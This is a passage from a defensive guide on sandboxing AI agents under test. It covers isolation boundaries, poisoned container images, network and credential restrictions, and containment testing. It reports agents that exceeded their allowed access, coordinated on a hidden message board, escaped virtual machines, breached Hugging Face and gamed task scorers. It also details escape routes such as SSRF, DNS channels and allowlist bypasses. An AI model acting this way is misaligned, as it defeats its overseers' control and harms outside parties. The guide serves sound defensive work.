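OpenAI lists independence between security controls among the lessons of the incident. To check for it, a tester can assume the agent is already root in the guest and list everything it can reach without another exploit. The list should include shared directories, access tokens, package servers, logging services and the interface that creates new sandboxes. Any item that can also change the host or its network rules gives the agent a way around both layers. The tester should then repeat the check for each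 supporting service, because an agent may take one over.

### Choosing a boundary

Official advice is fairly general about which boundary to use. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim guidance on AI agents on 20 August 2026. The centre advises organisations to separate the agent's execution from the supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model. It intends to replace the guidance with a formal version.

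The NCSC also provides a scale for isolating an agent's computing resources. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the scale as running from no isolation, where the agent shares a machine with other work, to dedicated hardware. A hypervisor that also runs other people's work therefore falls short of the highest level, however well it separates the virtual machines. The centre warns that agents may find flaws in technical controls, and it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their settings. For the riskiest activities, it prefers a disconnected environment that already contains the necessary tools and information.

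NVIDIA does not rank microVMs, Kata containers and full virtual machines in its advice on virtualisation. Any of them may be enough for a weak model, but the differences matter more for a model that can search for new vulnerabilities. The Trail of Bits trial supports using the smallest virtual machine monitor that can run the task. The tester should also remove displays, unused devices and unnecessary network features, since each adds code on the host that the agent can attack.

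Dedicated hardware is advisable for exploit-writing tests and is also worth the expense when testers disable a model's safeguards. It limits what an agent gains by escaping, and testers can reinstall the machine after a suspected escape, but it does not make an escape less likely. Tests that ask an agent to escape also need an outer sandbox around the one it is attacking.

The table applies only if the tester has patched the host and removed dangerous settings. If a task falls into several rows, the tester should follow the strictest one.

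| Test | Suitable boundary | Main cost or limitation | When it is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tools that cannot run code, on a host with nothing valuable | Ordinary container | Very little overhead | The agent gets a shell or can write its own programs |
| Simple coding or data tasks with a model that is weak at writing exploits | gVisor | Slower file and network operations; some Linux features missing | The task needs a real Linux kernel, or the model can find new flaws |
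| Coding benchmarks with unfamiliar software and a capable model | MicroVM with a small VMM, such as Firecracker | Needs KVM; no Windows, graphics processor or USB devices | The host also runs sensitive work or holds useful credentials |
| Windows software, unusual devices or a graphics processor | Full virtual machine with as few devices as possible | Slower start, more memory and far more code to attack | A capable agent shares the host with other people's tests |
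| Exploit writing, or a highly capable model with its safeguards off | MicroVM if the task allows it, otherwise a full virtual machine, on dedicated hardware | A separate machine that the tester can wipe | The sandbox can still reach shared services or accounts that control other systems |

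## Keeping poisoned images out

A microVM limits what code in a sandbox can reach, but not what the tester loads into the sandbox. Image poisoning means getting harmful content into an image, or substituting a harmful image for a trusted one. Agent tests offer many opportunities for this because they use so many images built by other people. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, each question in the coding benchmark SWE-bench needs its own environment, with a software project as it was just before its developers made a particular change. SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version, has 500 questions. Building that many images is slow, so testers have a strong reason to download ready-made ones.

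### How harm gets into an image

An attacker can publish a harmful image, perhaps under a name that resembles a trusted publisher's, and wait for people to use it. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026) cites a 2020 study that found 42 malicious images among 2.2 million on Docker Hub, Docker's public registry. A tester is unlikely to pick one of these by chance, but genuine benchmark images can be hard to tell from lookalikes. For example, the evaluation framework EvalScope downloads images for the benchmark SWE-bench Pro from a Docker Hub account called "jefzda" unless the tester changes the setting. Nothing suggests that these images are harmful, but the benchmark's code is in a repository under Scale AI's name, and a tester couldn't tell from the name "jefzda" that the account is connected to that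 repository.

An attacker who steals a publisher's credentials can upload images under the publisher's name. They can also move an existing tag to the new image, so that users of that tag receive it without changing their configuration.

Sometimes an honest publisher builds an image that includes a harmful package. Every image built on that one inherits the problem. Kapelinski and colleagues traced an accidental flaw in zlib, a compression library, from about 23,000 images to 1.13 million others built on them. A deliberate backdoor would spread the same way. Kaspersky points out that a Dockerfile typically describes only the layers added to an existing base image, so reading it may not reveal the backdoor.

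Many organisations also keep copies of images on an internal server, called a cache or mirror, so that their machines don't have to contact the public registry. An attacker who can change a copy there doesn't need the publisher's account. An attacker can also swap an approved image for another just before launch. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which attacked the test framework Harbor to look for weaknesses, includes an attack of this kind.

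### Where the harmful code runs

Building an image involves downloading packages and often running their installation scripts. This happens on the build machine before the agent's sandbox exists, so the sandbox cannot protect that machine from a harmful package. The build machine usually has internet access and may hold the credentials for uploading finished images, so a harmful package can steal those credentials or tamper with every image the machine builds afterwards. Testers should build on a disposable machine that cannot reach the test hosts, and supply the upload credentials only after the build steps have finished.

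A server that stores packages may also run code from them. On 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents had the Artifactory package server fetch a Ruby package they had prepared. A flaw in how Artifactory processed Ruby packages then let the agents run their own code on the server.

An image can attack the host while its container is starting, through runtime flaws like those in runc and containerd. Once the container is running, the image's code has to escape from it just as an agent would.

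Malicious code in a poisoned image can ruin a test even without escaping the sandbox or reaching a network, for example by altering the compiler or leaving the answer where the agent will find it. It can also read any keys the tester has put in the sandbox. Without a network it cannot send them to the attacker directly, but it could hide them in a file that the test framework collects. If the sandbox has no network connection and contains no secrets, and its boundary holds, only the test result is at risk.

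### Documented cases

In March 2024, developers discovered a backdoor in xz-utils, a compression package that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent two years earning the project's trust before adding the backdoor. Several Linux distributions had already shipped the compromised version, and images built from their software contained the backdoor too.

More than 16 months later, *Persistent Risk* (2025), by the security firm Binarly, reported that 12 Debian images with the backdoor were still on Docker Hub. Including images that other people had built on top of these, Binarly found more than 35 affected images. In three repositories, the newest available tag still contained the backdoor, so choosing the latest version would not have helped. The real total is probably higher, because Binarly checked only Debian-based images from a hand-compiled list of repositories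 and did not look for further images built on the ones it found.

Debian declined to remove its images because they are outdated, according to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*. Binarly considers it risky to leave them online but accepts that the practical danger is limited. An attacker would need the backdoor's private key and network access to a container running an SSH server, which accepts remote logins. Few agent sandboxes need an SSH server, so this backdoor would probably have stayed inactive in most tests. But a backdoor without those requirements could have stayed in the same images just as long.

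The attacks of 2026 were much shorter, but they were more dangerous for testers because they targeted tools that people run on build machines. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how attackers used stolen credentials to upload harmful versions of Trivy, a program that scans images for known vulnerabilities. The malware looked for cloud credentials, SSH keys, registry passwords and similar secrets. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, deleted the first harmful image about four hours after the attack began on 19 March. Early the next morning the attackers pointed the "latest" tag at harmful content again, and on 22 March they uploaded two more versions. The attack lasted just over three days. Some common ways of running Trivy give it access to the Docker control socket, and Docker advises anyone who ran a harmful version with that access to treat the whole host as compromised.

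A month later, attackers did the same to KICS, a tool from the company Checkmarx that scans configuration files for security mistakes. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that the attackers overwrote five tags and created two new ones. The altered program still scanned files normally but also sent the attackers the results, which often contain passwords and details of internal systems. Docker noticed the upload within about half an hour.

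Both tools came from their makers' own repositories, not from Docker Official Images, a collection that Docker curates. That collection has also been affected, since it includes the Debian repository where Binarly found the backdoored images.

### Answers left in benchmark images

Nobody appears to have published a scan of agent-benchmark images for malware or known vulnerabilities, so there is little evidence about how safe they are. However, researchers have found many images that contain the answers to the benchmark's tasks. For example, if a coding benchmark's image includes the project's entire version history, it may contain the developers' own fix, which the agent can look up.

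*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) notes that this happened first in SWE-bench and later in SWE-Bench Pro. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI developer Poolside, found the same problem in Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, and a milder form in SWE-bench Multilingual. All four agent benchmarks that Poolside used to test its Laguna models were open to cheating, through either the version history or a web search. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company repaired the images before running its tests and sent the repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers.

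Answers left in an image by accident can distort a result as badly as deliberate tampering. *Avalon-M1* (2026) removed them by rebuilding each project's repository so that an agent could not reach anything dated after the task. In an audit of 66 sessions on one benchmark after such a clean-up, agents in 24 sessions downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub instead. Cleaning the image therefore works only if the network rules also stop agents from downloading the answer.

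### The poisoned cache of July 2026

On 9 July 2026, an agent under test at OpenAI began attacking the company's supply of container images. OpenAI's test hosts got these images through Artifactory, which kept copies of images from outside registries. The agent's task was to exploit a program in a separate target container. If the agent could make that container start from the agent's own image, it could run commands there without finding the flaw it was supposed to exploit.

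Agents in related runs prepared the replacement. In a public archive, they found leaked credentials for an account at an outside storage service, and they uploaded their first image to that account 45 minutes later. The agent then sent Artifactory a request that exploited a zero-day, later numbered CVE-2026-66384. Artifactory interpreted the request one way to determine what to download and another way to determine the name to store it under. It therefore downloaded the agents' image and saved it as a trusted image from CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark.

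OpenAI confirmed the upload and the substitution, but found no evidence that any other workload downloaded or ran the agents' replacement image. If OpenAI's systems had created or restarted a suitable target container, they could have run the image automatically. The attack did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face.

Later requests for the CyberGym image could also have returned the agents' cached version, even in tests unrelated to this agent. Because an agent under test can poison images in this way, the sandboxes should not be able to reach the service that supplies images to the host. If agents need to install software during a test, a separate server should supply it. That server also needs protection, because OpenAI's agents used one such server, Artifactory, to reach the internet.

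### Pulling by tag and by digest

A tester who uses the Trivy image to scan other images before a test can request it by tag, as `aquasec/trivy:latest`, or by digest, as `aquasec/trivy@sha256:` followed by 64 characters. Docker lists version 0.69.3 as the last known clean release, so the tag presumably pointed to it on 18 March 2026, the day before the attack.

| Time of download | Tag `latest` | Digest recorded on 18 March | Digest recorded on 20 March, after the tag moved |
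|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Clean image | Clean image | Not yet recorded |
| 20 March, after the tag moved | Harmful image | Clean image | Harmful image |
| After the clean-up | Whatever the tag points to by then | Clean image | Nothing from Docker Hub, but the harmful image from any cache that kept it |

When the tester requests an image by its digest, Docker rejects any download that does not match. To get past this check, an attacker would need different content with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows how to produce that.

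The same check works against a poisoned cache. A host that requested the CyberGym image by its genuine digest would have rejected the agents' version, even though Artifactory had stored it under the trusted name. OpenAI has not said whether its hosts requested the image by tag or by digest.

The last column shows the weakness of digests, which only reveal whether an image has changed. A tester who recorded the digest on 20 March would have pinned the malware, and every later check would have passed. The Debian images with the xz backdoor also have valid digests.

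### The defences and their gaps

Smaller images are a sensible place to start, because every package is something an attacker could poison and a tester has to check. The median image in Kapelinski and colleagues' scan contained 205 software components. A database or web server beside the agent may need far fewer. The agent's own image is harder to reduce without affecting the test, but the tester can remove tools needed only for the build. A small image does not protect against an attacker who has stolen the publisher's credentials.

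After checking an image, testers should pin it by digest so that its content can't change. They should pin the finished image as well as its base, because a Dockerfile with a pinned base can still install the newest packages on top, and building it twice may produce different images. Testers can also easily pin the wrong thing. For example, EvalScope fixes the version of SWE-bench Pro's code but requests the benchmark's images by tag, so the environment could still change.

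A signature shows that the holder of a particular private key approved a particular digest. If the tester accepts only images signed with the publisher's key, an attacker who has only a stolen registry password cannot get a new image accepted. Signing doesn't stop an attacker who also has the key or controls the system that uses it. The Trivy attackers broke into Aqua's build pipeline, so they might have been able to get a signature from it. An image with a valid signature can also be unsafe, since a publisher can sign it without knowing that one of its packages contains a backdoor.

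Build provenance is a record of how an image was built, including the source code and build system used. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public framework, defines levels of build provenance. The first level requires only that the record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to produce and sign it, and the third also requires that service to separate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from the build steps.

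Provenance helps only if someone compares it with what they expect. Docker caught the harmful KICS images partly because their provenance listed an unfamiliar source repository, which the attackers had created a day earlier, and partly because Checkmarx had published no matching release. Checking only that a provenance record existed would have missed this. Checking provenance also cannot reveal harmful code that entered through the expected source and build system. *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* (Maher, 2026) describes a self-spreading attack on npm, the JavaScript package registry, whose packages had valid provenance.

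A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the packages in an image and their versions. When someone discovers a backdoor like the one in xz, a tester with an SBOM for every image can find the affected images in minutes. Without SBOMs, the tester has to open and examine each image. But an SBOM may omit a program that someone copied in by hand, and it can show the right name and version for a program that an attacker has altered.

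Scanners compare an image's components with databases of known vulnerabilities, and their results vary widely. Kapelinski and colleagues ran three scanners on 52,895 of the most widely used Docker Hub images. All three reported only 2.7% of the distinct findings, and 66.8% were each reported by a single scanner. The scanner that reported the most found about two thirds of the total. The researchers recommend using at least two scanners with different databases. That seems sensible, but they did not check whether the findings were correct, so some of the extra ones may be false alarms.

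A rule against all critical vulnerabilities would reject 93.4% of the images in the same scan. The flaws that matter most in an agent's sandbox are those that let an ordinary user become root. Failed scans also need attention, because a tester could easily mistake a missing report for a clean one. Trivy failed on about a fifth of the images, mostly because several copies were competing for the same local cache.

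Scanning for passwords and keys produces far more false alarms. TruffleHog flagged something in 76.9% of the images, but when Kapelinski and colleagues examined 1,100 of its findings by hand, only three looked like working credentials. A person or a second check should therefore review these findings before anyone rejects an image.

According to Docker, a vulnerability scanner would have found nothing to flag in the harmful Trivy image, because the attackers had not exploited a known flaw in the software. The scanner is also third-party software that runs close to the tester's credentials, so it should be pinned to a specific version and have no access to the Docker socket. Kapelinski and colleagues ran their scanners on image files already saved to disk, which makes that access unnecessary.

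Admission rules enforce these decisions when a container starts. Kubernetes, for example, can refuse any pod whose image comes from an unapproved registry, has no digest or lacks a required signature. The rule should check the digest that the host will run. If it approves only a tag, that tag may point to different content by the time the host looks it up. Such rules don't apply to containers started outside the cluster, such as on a laptop, and they cannot detect harmful content in an approved image.

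Finally, scheduled rebuilds replace old packages. Kapelinski and colleagues found a median of 414 known vulnerabilities in images updated within the past year and 1,085 in older ones. But a rebuild can also replace a clean package with a poisoned one, as happened to anyone who rebuilt on one of the backdoored Debian images in the month Debian published them.

### Pinning without falling behind

A pinned image receives no security updates, while a tag that follows the newest release can deliver an attacker's changes within minutes. Testers can avoid both problems by updating images separately from running them. Test runs use only digests, and a regular update job changes those digests after a few checks:

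1. Look up the current digest for each base image and rebuild on a disposable machine.
2. Verify the signatures and provenance, compare the new component list with the old one, and scan the result.
3. Run a known correct solution, and check that the image doesn't contain the answer.
4. Have a person approve the new digest, and record it with the results of every run that uses it.

Waiting before adopting a new release also helps. A week's delay would have avoided both the Trivy and KICS attacks, but not the xz attack, because the affected Debian images date from 11 March 2024 and the attack was not discovered until the end of that month. A delay also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, so testers should skip it for an urgent security fix and examine that release more carefully.

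How soon to update an image depends on what it does. Package servers, databases and other services that the agent can contact need fixes quickly, because the agent can attack them over the network. Scanners and build tools run with more access and seldom need the newest features, so a longer delay before updating them makes sense. The agent's own image can usually wait for the regular update if the sandbox is sealed and the host is patched.

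Some benchmark images have to keep old software. An exploit-writing task needs its vulnerable program, and a coding task may work only with the library versions the project used at the time. Testers should keep these parts fixed and rely on the isolation boundary around them for security.

But an image with a fault in the task itself needs replacing. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model, states that SWE-bench's official images still contained the fixes agents are supposed to write. The model's developers solved this by moving to the newest image. A tester who had pinned the old digest would have kept the leak. Rebuilding from source is not always safer. Poolside found that SWE-PolyBench's maintainers had corrected their published images but not the code that builds them, so a tester who built the images independently would have reintroduced the answers.

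If a pinned image turns out to be harmful, testers need to do more than change the digest in the configuration. Copies may remain on test hosts, build machines and internal mirrors, and Docker warns that downloading a clean version does not remove them. An image built for several types of processor has one digest for the whole set and another for each type, so testers should search for every digest. They should also replace every credential the harmful image could have read. Docker recommends revoking all of these credentials together before issuing new ones, because an attacker may be able to get back in with any that remain valid.

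## Restricting networks, credentials and supporting services

Even with a clean image and a strong boundary, an agent can often contact a package server, a web cache or a store for results. Each of these services has its own software flaws and permissions, and often connects to networks the sandbox cannot reach. An agent that takes one over gains its permissions and network access without breaking out of the container. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) warns that if a workload can take over a destination on its allowlist, it can reach everything that destination can. Testers who review egress, the traffic leaving a test environment, need to consider what each permitted service could do if an agent controlled it, as well as what data might leave through it.

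### What a permitted service adds

A package proxy downloads software from public registries and keeps copies for the sandboxes, so only the proxy needs an internet connection. Some proxies have a flaw called server-side request forgery (SSRF), which lets a user make the server fetch an address the user chooses. An agent that finds this flaw can reach the internet through the proxy, even if the firewall around the sandbox works as intended. A web cache, which supplies copies of web pages, carries a similar risk. If it also forwards requests that submit data, an agent can write to outside websites through it.

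Network restrictions can easily overlook name lookups. Before a program contacts a server by name, it requests the address through the Domain Name System (DNS), and the request reaches the DNS server responsible for that name. Whoever runs that server can read data hidden in the name and hide a reply in the answer. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that the security firm BeyondTrust found such a channel in an Amazon code sandbox configured to have no network access. Amazon considers the lookups intended behaviour. It advises customers who need complete isolation to use a private network mode, and recommends a firewall for DNS traffic. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), Docker Sandboxes had a similar gap because its allowlist covered web traffic but not lookups.

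Rented cloud machines usually have a metadata service, an internal address that gives programs temporary credentials for the machine's cloud account. A sandbox that can reach this address may gain the machine's permissions, and a microVM doesn't necessarily prevent this. zabuqasem's *Cracks in the Bedrock* summarises research on another Amazon agent product, whose microVMs had a metadata service that did not require a session token. A server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in the agent's program could therefore have exposed the credentials.

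Shared credentials make it hard to tell which run took a given action, and the tester can't revoke one run's access without interrupting the others. Shared writable storage lets runs communicate, even if the tester didn't intend it to. For example, agents can leave messages in a server's download cache.

Programs outside the sandbox can also trust its output too much. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It found a flaw that let it write files where the hidden copy was stored, copied the library and received a reward for the result. A scoring script, file viewer or developer's editor can create a similar vulnerability if it runs instructions in an agent's files.

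A complete coding agent installed in the sandbox also has to contact its model. The AI company Prime Intellect points out that this connection gives even a nominally offline test a route to any web tools on the model's servers.

### The warnings of May and June 2026

OpenAI's July 2026 incident involved most of these weaknesses. The company ran training and tests in containers that were meant to have no direct internet connection. Depending on the task, a container could use the Artifactory package server and WebCache, which retrieved internet content under central rules.

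OpenAI traces the first warnings to training runs. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which the network controls blocked. It tried to make Artifactory, the package server, fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note on Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same Artifactory credentials and nothing separated the server's users, so they could do this without exploiting a flaw or getting past the network block.

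By 26 May, agents had found an SSRF flaw that gave them internet access through Artifactory. The same day, other agents reached the Hugging Face platform through WebCache. They found six user tokens that were already exposed online, used them to create a repository and set up a small relay for web traffic. WebCache should have rejected requests that changed anything on an outside site. At about this time, an internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access, but agents kept using Artifactory.

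On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym tasks made themselves administrators of Artifactory by using the shared credentials and exploiting a flaw in how the server renewed access tokens. GitLab identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-65616. The agents then installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

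The agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable late on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable paths. These changes seemed to work at first, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

The repair addressed the flaws OpenAI knew about, but sandboxes still shared a complex server with internet access. The leaders responsible for incident response also did not yet understand the message board's significance. OpenAI could have kept the tests paused until it had removed the server or given each run a separate one.

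### From the package server to Hugging Face

Agents reached the internet through Artifactory again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. Later that day they started a new message board, this time by putting messages in the names of directories in Artifactory's cache. The shared credentials had been removed, but agents could still write to the shared cache. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, creating the message board required only the permissions an agent needs to install packages.

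Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

A message board makes one agent's discovery available to all the others. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out by itself. The chance that at least one of 1,200 agents succeeds is:

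1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%

Suppose 1,200 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of the test environment. An average of 1.2 will know the way out if the agents can't communicate, but all of them may if they share a message board. The 0.1% is invented, and real agents' chances aren't independent, but the example shows why a shared service can turn an unlikely escape into a widespread one. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others.

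On 9 July, two agents broke the virtual machine boundary. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked a direct connection but not the route through Artifactory. Agents also took over a CyberGym application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left online without a login, and used it as a relay. Modal says its own isolation held.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next morning, an agent uploaded a specially made dataset to Hugging Face. One of the company's servers processed it and returned the server's own settings, including production credentials. The processing software should not have let an uploaded file determine which of the server's files it opened.

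That afternoon, an agent used another flaw to run a command on one of these servers. The servers had access to credentials for other systems, so the agents could spread. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several Kubernetes clusters. They ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. Some permission limits worked. For example, one agent's temporary credentials did not let it read the cluster's secrets.

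Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the attack's roughly 17,600 actions failed. Agents can keep trying after that many failures, so a control that mainly makes an attack tedious offers little protection against them.

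OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to find out how the ExploitGym scorer worked. Agents had already worked out how to generate the secret flags, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. The investigators base this conclusion on about 1,300 transcripts, although they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the answers secret would not have removed the agents' motive.

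Removing impossible tasks would probably have helped more. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. Agents given more time to work were also more likely to join the board.

### Eleven days to an alert

Hugging Face stopped the attack on 13 July and disclosed it three days later. On 17 July, OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alert that led to the discovery until 19 July, 11 days after agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure, including through the kernel exploit described earlier.

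The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored at an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Staff had seen parts of the problem in May, June and early July, but OpenAI had no process that connected these warnings and made someone clearly responsible for stopping the tests.

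Independent evidence covers only part of this history. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied mainly the events of 7 to 13 July. They did not check OpenAI's own report, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report they wrote. Their findings and Hugging Face's disclosures support the central account of the attack, but the details of the May and June warnings come mainly from OpenAI.

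### Broken boundaries and open connections

The 2026 incidents that news reports often call escapes had different causes. OpenAI's agents broke through boundaries in July. In UK AISI's test later that month, which the institute described in August, the agents stayed inside their virtual machines and used an internet connection the testers had deliberately provided. In OpenAI's separate accident with the testing company Irregular, an internet connection was open by mistake.

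Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* claims that Irregular hosted the environments for both companies and for OpenAI. That can't be true of the Hugging Face incident, which began in OpenAI's own research environment, but ITPro may mean the separate accident. If Anthropic's and Meta's tests had the same kind of misconfiguration, their models may not have had to break through any boundary. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* says Google DeepMind's models also caused breaches, but doesn't give a cause.

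Testers can find an open connection by trying to reach outside addresses from inside the sandbox, and they can usually close it by changing a setting. That check wouldn't reveal a flaw in a permitted service. To protect against such a flaw, testers have to remove the service or limit what it can reach.

### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

A filter may fail even when the sandbox contacts only approved servers. Vercel Sandbox, a commercial service for running untrusted code, runs each sandbox in a Firecracker microVM. A firewall on the host checks the traffic, so an agent that gains root inside the microVM still can't change the firewall's rules.

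On 12 October 2026, the security start-up AIR reported a way around that firewall. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the flaw involves digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity. A sandbox could send an approved server a specially made certificate that caused the server to contact an attacker's server and pass on data. The sandbox never contacted the attacker directly, so its traffic looked normal.

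According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time to develop a patch. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule out the possibility. Until a patch is available, testers who use the service should block all outbound traffic while untrusted code runs. If a task needs a connection, they should put nothing in the sandbox that would be harmful to leak. Other products with domain allowlists may have similar gaps, because an allowlist controls where a sandbox connects but not what the approved server does next.

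### Restricting access without ruining the test

The safest starting point is a sandbox with no outbound network access, including to DNS and the cloud metadata service. Testers should confirm from inside the sandbox that this traffic is blocked, because software can apply its rules incorrectly. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, written for Vercel, Tuttle (2026) mentions empty allowlists that permitted traffic instead of blocking it. Tuttle also notes that complete disconnection makes many workloads impractical, and suggests opening connections only for the part of a run that needs them.

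A sandbox doesn't need a package server if its image already contains everything the task needs. In The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*, Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, calls the agents' access to a caching proxy "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI replies, in effect, that some of its workloads needed packages. Both claims can be true, because a setup that suits general training may be too permissive for a test of hacking ability.

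If an agent has to choose its own packages, a read-only mirror is safer than a proxy that downloads on request. The tester fills the mirror in advance and disconnects it from the internet, so an agent that takes over the mirror gains no outside connection. Requests must not create directories, log entries or anything else that another run can read. Giving each run its own copy of the mirror is safer still.

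Testers who have to keep an ordinary proxy can reduce the risk. GitLab recommends blocking administrative and token-renewal functions that sandboxes never use, letting the proxy connect only to the registries it serves, and watching for unusual traffic. It also advises protecting internal services as if they were on the public internet whenever untrusted code can reach them. Blocking individual functions is the weakest of these measures, since OpenAI did that in early July and the agents found others. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that a later Artifactory release listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

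Each run should have its own credentials, which permit only what the task requires and expire when the run ends. Vercel's firewall can keep credentials out of the sandbox by adding them to approved requests on the host. An agent can still misuse that access during the run, but it can't copy the key for later. The host program that holds the keys can also have flaws. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that a change to a third-party add-on could make Docker Sandboxes release keys to unapproved destinations. Version 0.55.0, from 30 November 2026, fixes this.

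Short lifetimes for credentials do not help if an agent can create new ones, as OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory's stolen signing key. After such a theft, testers have to replace the signing key as well as the tokens.

Results should leave the sandbox in simple formats, such as plain text with a size limit. If the scoring program has to open complex files or run the agent's code, it should do so in a second sandbox that holds no credentials.

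Separate accounts and networks limit the damage when these measures fail. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. They also created load balancers that potentially exposed internal systems to internet traffic. Using a testing-only account with no right to change network rules or read other teams' secrets would have prevented both.

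All of these restrictions cost something, and some can change what a test measures.

| Restriction | Cost to the test |
|---|---|
| No egress by default | Tasks that need live websites fail, and the result may understate what an attacker with internet access could do |
| Packages loaded beforehand | Images take longer to prepare, and the agent cannot choose other tools |
| Read-only mirror | Missing or outdated packages can make a capable agent fail |
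| Separate short-lived credentials | The tester needs a system to issue them, and a long run may outlast its access |
| No shared writable state | Runs cannot reuse each other's downloads, and agents cannot collaborate unless the tester provides a channel |
| Separate accounts and networks | More machines and administration, and slower transfer of results |

Testers can recover some realism by putting recorded websites or imitation services on the sandbox's private network. This works well for a known target, but not for a test of how an agent searches the open web. A tester running an open-web test has to accept some risk, and should remove every other credential and connection.

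### OpenAI's changes and the September failure

OpenAI's plan of action, published in August, makes several of these changes permanent. It bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service, although some may use a cached-content service. These workloads run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. Further controls are meant to prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach.

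This addresses the main route the agents used in July, but agents had written to Hugging Face through WebCache, the cached-content service, in May. A replacement for high-risk tests should therefore return only stored copies and reject all other requests. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI's plan also includes changes to training and monitoring.

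In September, another OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to have no connection. It used what the company called a "gap" to send at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. A human reviewer acknowledged an alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and it took more than two hours for someone to stop it by hand. OpenAI paused training with tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap, and said it would not resume training that particular model. The reported queries were trivial, but an agent could also use such a connection to send out a password.

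## Testing and watching whether the containment holds

A tester can follow good advice on settings, patches and networks and still leave a gap. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests that their instructions described as offline simulations. Misconfigured network containers had left paths to the internet open, and the models ran without real-time monitoring for misuse. A simple connection test would probably have revealed the open paths. To find less obvious gaps, testers have to let an agent attack the sandbox and then monitor the sandbox during ordinary runs.

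### A sandbox inside a sandbox

A tester who asks an agent to escape should assume that it will succeed, and therefore puts the sandbox inside a second boundary, usually a virtual machine. The tester places a harmless marker between the two, such as a file containing a random string. An agent that returns the string has left the sandbox but is still inside the virtual machine.

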